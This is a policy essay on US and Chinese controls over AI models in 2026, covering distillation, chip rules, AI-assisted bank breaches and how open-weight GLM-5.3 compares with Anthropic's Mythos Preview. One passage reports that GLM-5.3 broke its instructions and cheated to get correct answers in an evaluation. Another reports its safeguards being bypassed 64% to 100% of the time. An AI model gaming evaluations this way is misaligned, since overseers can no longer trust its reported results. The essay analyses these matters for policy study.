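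Mark Montgomery of FDD said companies would "as always" put a lower initial cost ahead of security (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If that's right, a cheap and capable American open-weight model would do more than a warning to discourage the use of Chinese models. It would also give attackers another model that nobody can monitor, and the parts of the plan made public so far don't seem to address that risk.

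In October, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Two broader proposals were pending. The China FIREWALL Act would stop the government from buying software built on Chinese models, and section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models made by ten named developers or derived from those models. Zhou notes that "derived" would include distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. American labs also train on Chinese models' outputs, so a contractor might have to ask what its American supplier's model was trained on.

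The table shows how far each measure had got by 9 December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licence rules for advanced chips | In force as Commerce regulations |
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek models | Law since December 2025, in the previous defence act |
| Civilian agencies' ban on DeepSeek | In force by order since October 2026 |
| Export rule for weights above 10²⁶ operations | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
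| Licence requirement for Fable and Mythos | Lifted after 18 days |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | In the agreed defence bill, awaiting final votes |
| H.R. 8283, on model extraction | Approved by a House committee, not enacted |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in October 2026, not enacted |

Congress had passed no law against distillation and no general law governing who could use American models. Private companies in the United States could use Chinese models freely.

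### The NSA and cryptography research

American export rules generally exempt published research, and courts have given it some protection as speech. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment covers the source code of encryption software. Unpublished methods have less protection, since a company that shares them with a foreigner may be exporting technology. The government can therefore control a discovery more easily before anyone publishes it.

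In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had found weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They had reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

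The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Their statement did not announce a pause. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, by mid-2027 instead of several years later. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography.

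Outsiders can't tell how serious the weaknesses are, because nobody has named the affected algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out that on 2 December a joint notice from three government agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". The notices are compatible if an attack is possible but still difficult or expensive.

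The NSA's request has an obvious defensive purpose, since publishing a working attack before banks and ministries have changed their encryption would help hackers. But the agency also breaks other countries' codes, and a secret weakness helps it do so until the target switches to safer encryption. There is no public evidence about whether the NSA has used these weaknesses. It has publicly urged everyone to switch quickly, which suggests that keeping the weaknesses for itself is not its main aim.

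A pause would also bind only the two companies that agreed to it. They acknowledged in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made the same point that week in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, arguing for careful disclosure but against slower research. A pause would give a Chinese lab time to catch up if it is close to the same discovery. If no Chinese lab is close, restricting the details gives defenders time. The companies compromised by announcing that the weaknesses exist but withholding how to exploit them. This seems sensible in either case, although rivals can learn from the announcement that there is something to find.

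### China's own controls

China restricts foreign models at home more thoroughly than the United States restricts Chinese ones. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and those whose services could sway public opinion must also register and pass a security assessment. Regulators can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China anyway.

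The 2023 rules do not cover an organisation that uses a model only internally. A police unit that uses Claude for its own reports probably doesn't break them, though it may well break China's laws on state secrets by pasting surveillance files into the model. Chinese officials have as much reason as American ones to stop such disclosures, but the offices described in Anthropic's report suggest that they don't always succeed.

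Beijing has also discouraged purchases of chips that Washington was willing to let China buy. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and told large technology companies to stop buying another of its chips for the Chinese market. Reuters reported that November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. Nvidia's chip sales to China therefore depend on Chinese policy as well as American export policy.

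China's State Council, its cabinet, supports open-weight models and has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House committees treat this as a plan to make other countries dependent. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This wording is not the State Council's, but it fits the committees' reading fairly well. Releasing open-weight models also has a commercial explanation, because a lab with too few chips to serve foreign customers can still attract them by letting them run its models on their own computers.

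Beijing supports openness but still restricts what leaves the country. In 2026, it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). China has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House committees. Their report is American and cites other reports for this claim, so it is weak evidence of a settled plan. Some Chinese developers have already tightened their licences, requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

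Beijing would have reason to limit foreign access to its models if they became good enough at hacking to help its adversaries, which was Washington's worry about Mythos. But doing so would undercut the Commerce Ministry's complaints about American restrictions and make Chinese models less attractive to the foreign companies Beijing hopes to win over. The limits could apply only to new models, because China cannot recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

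## Do access controls make anyone safer? The argument and its premises

The argument for keeping Chinese users away from American models has four premises:

1. American models help state-linked actors in ways that the available substitutes don't.
2. Access controls deny them that help, or at least delay it.
3. The delay is worth what it costs.
4. Americans make good use of the lead that the controls protect.

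The controls make people safer only if all four premises are true, and whether they are true can depend on the ability in question. For example, an American model may be far better than a Chinese one at steering a drone but hardly better at summarising newspapers. A rule that bars everyone in China therefore needs a broader defence than a rule about one dangerous ability.

### The South Korean bank breaches

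On 30 September 2026, news emerged that several of South Korea's largest banks had been hacked. Two weeks later, the country's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). President Lee Jae Myung said AI had made it possible "to hack with ease even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

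The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP call the breaches "an early warning" in their report on Chinese models, and cite public accounts of the attack. Those accounts originate with CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). CrowdStrike, an American security company, found the attacker's servers and records of the work in open directories on them. The attacker ran Artex, the Chinese hacking framework, mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for other sessions in Claude Code, according to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026).

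The committees therefore accurately described a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used Grok, an American model, though apparently in a supporting role. Claude Code is Anthropic's program, but CrowdStrike did not name Claude among the models powering it.

CrowdStrike has not shown any link to a state. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), it thinks the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, although the records contained no specific plan for making any. In one session, the attacker asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher from a university in Guangdong, after first entering a birth date that would make the person 19. The headline of Coker (2026), *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, goes a little further than this evidence. Until more is known,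 the attacker is best classed as a private actor.

The case is still relevant to states, because a government can use any tool that a lone criminal can. It shows that an attacker relying mostly on cheap Chinese models could get into major banks, but not that the models were especially good. Park reported that by 8 October, regulators had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had checked. The regulator's chairman admitted that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

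There is some evidence about state-linked groups too. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that ran Artex on DeepSeek and another commercial model. Kang Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw state-affiliated Chinese groups more than double their attack volume after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. The groups evidently found these models useful, though more attacks do not necessarily mean more successful ones.

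Price is part of the attraction. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far through the network. But on short hacking tasks that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4 Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A ministry can afford the difference, so price matters more to criminals and small contractors.

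The first premise looks false for routine break-ins, because attackers already have substitutes that are good enough, and they often prefer them. The premise was much more plausible in the summer of 2026 for finding unknown flaws and turning them into working attacks. In British and American tests that July, Kimi K3 could not exploit any of the browser flaws, while the best American models exploited about half.

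### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the general public because it could build complete attacks on software without human help. Selected defenders got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, which was meant to give them a head start before attackers had anything similar. They used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic.

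Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported. Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as the example.

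The House chairmen repeated this finding without naming Anthropic. They wrote that an American developer had found Z.ai's model comparable to one "deemed too dangerous for general release just five months earlier". They also cited CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but CAISI was comparing it with other open models. The claim that it matches Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic.

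Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter controls on Chinese labs, which is a reason to look for other measurements. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests and found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so it matched the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits and weaker at other kinds of hacking. The House committees' term "comparable" is therefore reasonable for exploits but may be too generous for hacking in general.

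Test scores could also overstate the model's ability. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed multistage attacks, but that in a separate evaluation the model broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers. An intelligence service would have to check such an agent's work, which would take up some of the time the agent saved.

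GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude with its safeguards on. This was again a company testing a rival's product, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of other recent open-weight models. A capable state could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards anyway, and the House chairmen estimate that the computing would cost a few thousand dollars.

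By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to build attacks, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, eWeek reported. American models could therefore still help attackers more than GLM-5.3 could in the autumn of 2026, but only by the difference between these two models, and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5.

### How long a denial can last

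Suppose an American model gains an ability in month 0, its developer bans a user in month b, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears in month g. The user goes without the ability for at most g − b months, or not at all if the ban comes after the open-weight model. The table uses the House committees' figure of five months for g.

| Situation | Shut out (b) | Open substitute (g) | Longest possible denial |
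|---|---|---|---|
| Only vetted organisations ever get the model | Month 0 | Month 5 | 5 months |
| The developer bans the user after two months | Month 2 | Month 5 | 3 months |
| The developer bans the user after six months | Month 6 | Month 5 | None |

These are upper limits, because a user who finds a reseller in three weeks loses only three weeks. Other estimates of the gap in hacking would change the first row only slightly. AISI's tests produced a range of four to seven months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, hacked about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months.

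The limit applies separately to each new ability. Because American models keep improving, a user with only open models stays about five months behind for as long as the gap lasts. The delays don't accumulate, so after three years of perfect controls the user would still be about five months behind.

Mythos Preview is a good test of access controls, because Anthropic restricted it from the first day and has reported no attempts to distil it. Z.ai still released an open model with a similar ability to build exploits within about five months. It seems to have done so without copying Mythos Preview, although it used older American models in its work on hacking.

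Controls on who may use a model therefore can't make g much longer. Controls on distillation and chips might, because they slow the labs that build the substitutes. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic says the American lead would have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. If he is right, and the same applies to hacking, stopping distillation could more than double the longest period of denial in the table.

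Fedasiuk (2026) expects a smaller effect than Chhabra does. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, he argues that ending distillation attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, since Chinese labs also do serious research of their own. DeepSeek's efficiency gains in R1, for example, came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning. His view fits the Mythos Preview case better than Chhabra's, but one case isn't enough to show which view is right.

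Measuring the delay in months can also mislead. CNAS (2026) argues that the risk from Chinese models depends on what they can do as well as how far behind they are. A South Korean bank with an unpatched server is no safer because its attacker uses a model that is half a year old.

A temporary denial can still do lasting good if defenders use the time, because a flaw they repair during those five months stays repaired after the open model arrives. AISI calls the gap a preparation time for this reason. But finding 10,000 flaws is only the first step, since someone has to write each repair and the software's owners have to install it.

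The delay is less useful outside hacking. A Uyghur activist abroad has no equivalent of a software patch to apply before Chinese models get better at finding people, so a few months' delay mostly postpones the harm from surveillance.

### What a developer stops seeing

When a developer bans a state-linked user, it also stops seeing what that user does. Anthropic learned of the Syrian recruitment effort and the state security bureau's manual because the operators used Claude. If the same people run GLM-5.3 on their own server, neither Z.ai nor Anthropic will see the work.

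Nearly all the Chinese users in Anthropic's cases were already breaking its location rules. A developer can monitor users who evade a ban until it succeeds in blocking them. The trade-off between blocking users and monitoring them therefore comes more from enforcement than from the rule itself, and it grows as enforcement improves.

Investigators can still learn about an attack in other ways. When AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, the security firm Dream reconstructed much of what they did. According to Kang Lee, up to eight agents mapped 21 systems over four days, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. But Dream could not tell which model the agents had used.

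In the Hong Kong case, the security company Hunt.io found an attacker's open directory and alerted the victims and their national response teams a week before publishing *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike found the bank attacker's records in much the same way. Both discoveries depended on a mistake by the attacker and came after at least some of the damage. A developer that sees the requests has a chance to act during an operation.

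Some uses of Chinese models are also visible to the companies that run them. Bot Mutiny reported that CrowdStrike thinks the bank attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a proxy reseller. If so, whoever ran the model handled the attacker's requests and could, in principle, have noticed a series of attacks on banks. Monitoring by a Chinese provider might therefore have helped. This attacker seems to have used a service, although the House chairmen cite the breaches to warn about weights that anyone can download. As more attackers move to such services, Chinese companies will be able to see activity that American companies no longer can, but the Chinese companies publish no reports on criminal use.

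A developer could leave a hostile account open to monitor it, but it would then be helping the user unless it secretly made the answers worse. This is fairly easy to defend for a few days, while the developer identifies victims and related accounts, but not for months in which the model translates messages to potential informants.

This visibility also has limited value. Careful operators may never have revealed themselves, and an office running DeepSeek on its own server was already out of sight. Losing sight of the others matters, but a developer shouldn't keep supplying its best hacking model to a hostile intelligence service just to keep watching it. For translations or press summaries, a Chinese model could do nearly as well, so the information lost through a ban may well be worth more than the little the ban denies the user.

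### Customers, mistakes and the pull of Chinese models

The revenue that Anthropic gives up by refusing companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party matters mainly to Anthropic. It also matters for safety if those customers' fees go to Chinese labs instead and fund more capable models with weaker safeguards.

Toner told senators that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate users by mistake and could make American companies less competitive. The number of mistakes could be large. Seth reported that Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing "millions of accounts per week" that facilitated distillation. The campaigns Anthropic has described used thousands of accounts each, so his figure probably includes many accounts closed almost as soon as they were opened. Even if one closure in a thousand were a mistake, two million closures a week would affect 2,000 innocent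 customers.

Access controls also shut out some defenders. A security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, and that he worried restrictions would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate threats. After the bank breaches, South Korea considered easing the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet so that banks could use more AI in their defences. If American developers or officials are slow to approve foreign banks, those banks can download GLM-5.3, which is also available to their attackers.

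Axios also noted that researchers without Mythos could already find many of the flaws it finds. Restricting access therefore harms defenders less, but it is also less effective against attackers, who can use the researchers' methods.

Critics of access controls warn that they push customers towards Chinese models. That happened in 2024, when OpenAI blocked Chinese developers and Alibaba and Zhipu offered to take them on. But the controls explain much less about why customers elsewhere choose Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash could buy any American model and still chose Chinese ones for some work. The House committees found that price, performance and the freedom to adapt the models were driving adoption.

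Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price, according to Fedasiuk. Nvidia profits when more people run models from any country, so his advice is also good for his business. But a company with an ordinary task and a tight budget does gain from a cheaper model. The investor Bill Gurley objected on principle to treating open models as a danger to be licensed, arguing that this goes against the free market.

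Supporters of open weights also have a safety argument. AISI, which worries about misuse of these models, acknowledges that people can run them privately, rely on them not to change, and use them for safety research that requires access to the weights. A hospital that downloads GLM-5.3 can search its own systems for flaws without sending a map of its network to a foreign company. Fasano and colleagues agree that the model's abilities can help defenders.

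The disagreement is partly about timing. Z.ai gave vetted partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before it released the weights. It also planned to reserve some sensitive hacking functions for trusted users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Three days after Z.ai announced the model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned publicly about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that warning because it sells a closed rival, but two weeks is very little time for defenders, since many organisations take longer than that to install an existing patch.

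Fedasiuk's proposal would avoid some of these drawbacks. He wants the United States to sanction labs that commit fraud on an industrial scale, and to leave distillation and open models alone. He points out that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. His test would cover MiniMax's shell company and the thousands of false accounts in Alibaba's campaign. Unlike the House bill on model extraction, it would spare a start-up that broke a contract under its own name. It would do nothing about a state-linked user who downloads a model.

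The delay probably does more good than harm when a developer restricts a new and dangerous ability to vetted defenders who can make repairs in the meantime. Mythos Preview is the clearest example. A ban on all use from China is harder to justify on safety grounds, since it denies most users very little and excludes people who pose no threat.

Some refusals don't depend on this calculation. Claude should not choose ten citizens for the police to control, even if DeepSeek would do it a minute later. A developer can reasonably refuse to take part without claiming that the refusal makes the citizens safer.

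### What Americans do with the lead

Supporters of the controls argue that a lead gives a lab time for safety work. If its rivals keep the same pace, a lab that is seven months ahead can spend three months testing a dangerous model and still be four months ahead, but the same delay would put a lab with a one-month lead behind.

Project Glasswing is the best evidence that American developers sometimes use a lead this way. Anthropic could have sold its model widely but instead gave defenders the first chance to use it. Seth reported that the White House also began an effort in July 2026 to coordinate the handling of software flaws with AI companies. Both efforts used a period when attackers were unlikely to have an equivalent model.

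It is much less clear that a lead over China makes American labs more careful in general. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with DeepSeek. If OpenAI delays a model for three months, it may lose customers to Google long before a Chinese lab catches up. American labs can use the national lead for safety work only if they slow down together or the government makes them.

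Outsiders also can't easily tell how the companies spend their time. Toner told the Senate that the leading labs aim to build systems smarter than people and describe severe risks in their own documents, yet Congress and the executive branch have little visibility into the work. She asked for developers to disclose their test results, why they consider their precautions sufficient, and how much AI is already speeding up AI research. She also said that worries about stolen technology must not become an excuse for withholding this information. If the companies published it, people could judge whether they use a protected lead to do more safety work or just to build the next model faster.

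The American government's record is mixed. It has warned about misuse and helped defenders, but it also tried to punish Anthropic for insisting on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons, treating that caution as a threat to the supply chain. It is therefore not obvious that the government can be trusted with a lead in AI that is meant to improve safety.

Chinese officials also object that the American lead endangers them. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos as a threat, and Beijing calls American restrictions "AI hegemony". Chinese agencies' own hacking makes it hard to take the complaint entirely at face value. But Beijing has no more reason to rely on an American promise to use a seven-month lead responsibly than Americans would have to rely on a Chinese one. A lead can make Americans safer while making people in China less safe, so whether the fourth premise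 holds depends on who "anyone" includes.

### Racing and slowing down

Critics reply that protecting a lead keeps both countries racing. American officials point to China's progress as a reason to move faster, and Chinese officials respond to restrictions by investing in their own chips and models. The race then becomes an argument against caution. Kang Lee notes that opponents of a voluntary slowdown fear its effect on competition with China. In mid-September 2026, after industry leaders said the technology's development needed to slow, President Trump announced a new agency called AI Force.

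The controls also slow China, because a lab with fewer chips trains fewer models, however determined its government is. China wanted its own AI industry before the United States restricted chips, so it would probably have pursued one anyway, if less urgently. The net effect on China's speed is uncertain, but in the short run the chip shortage has probably slowed Chinese labs more than the extra motivation has helped them.

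The effect on American speed may be worse. If people accept the race as a reason not to slow down, they will never consider the lead large enough to do so. Supporters of the controls argue that a lead gives American labs time to test, but they seldom say how many months ahead the United States would have to be before its labs should stop to do it. Without such a figure, nobody has committed to using that time.

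A joint slowdown would avoid this problem, since neither side would fear that the other was catching up. But each government might keep racing even if it preferred a joint slowdown, because the worst outcome for either is to slow down alone. Each would need a way to check that the other had slowed down, which is difficult when the most advanced models are secret.

The current American lead also complicates such an agreement. If both countries stopped training stronger models now, the United States would stay ahead and China would be accepting second place. Washington could offer something in return, such as more chips or access to defensive models. The controls might therefore be useful in negotiations, but only if Washington was willing to give some of them up. A freeze that locked in a smaller lead might be more acceptable to Beijing but less attractive to Washington.

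### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Diplomats from the two governments first met to discuss AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was short and included no means of inspection, but it showed that the two countries could settle a narrow question while competing on almost everything else.

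Gizmodo noted that the American advisory on distillation came out in September 2026, as further talks on AI security approached. An accusation just before a negotiation can be a way to gain leverage, but it can also make the other side less willing to discuss how its labs work, and a safety agreement would require that discussion.

China and the United States might find it easier to agree on measures against criminal hacking, such as the South Korean breaches, than on a slowdown. Criminals who can use Artex and a cheap model against banks in Seoul can use them against banks in Shanghai, so both governments have an interest in better safeguards and longer warning before a lab releases a model that is good at hacking. Part of such an agreement would be simple to check for open-weight models, because each country's testers can download the other's models and see whether they refuse to attack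 a bank. Checking would be much harder for closed models that neither government lets the other examine, which in 2026 included the models most capable at hacking.
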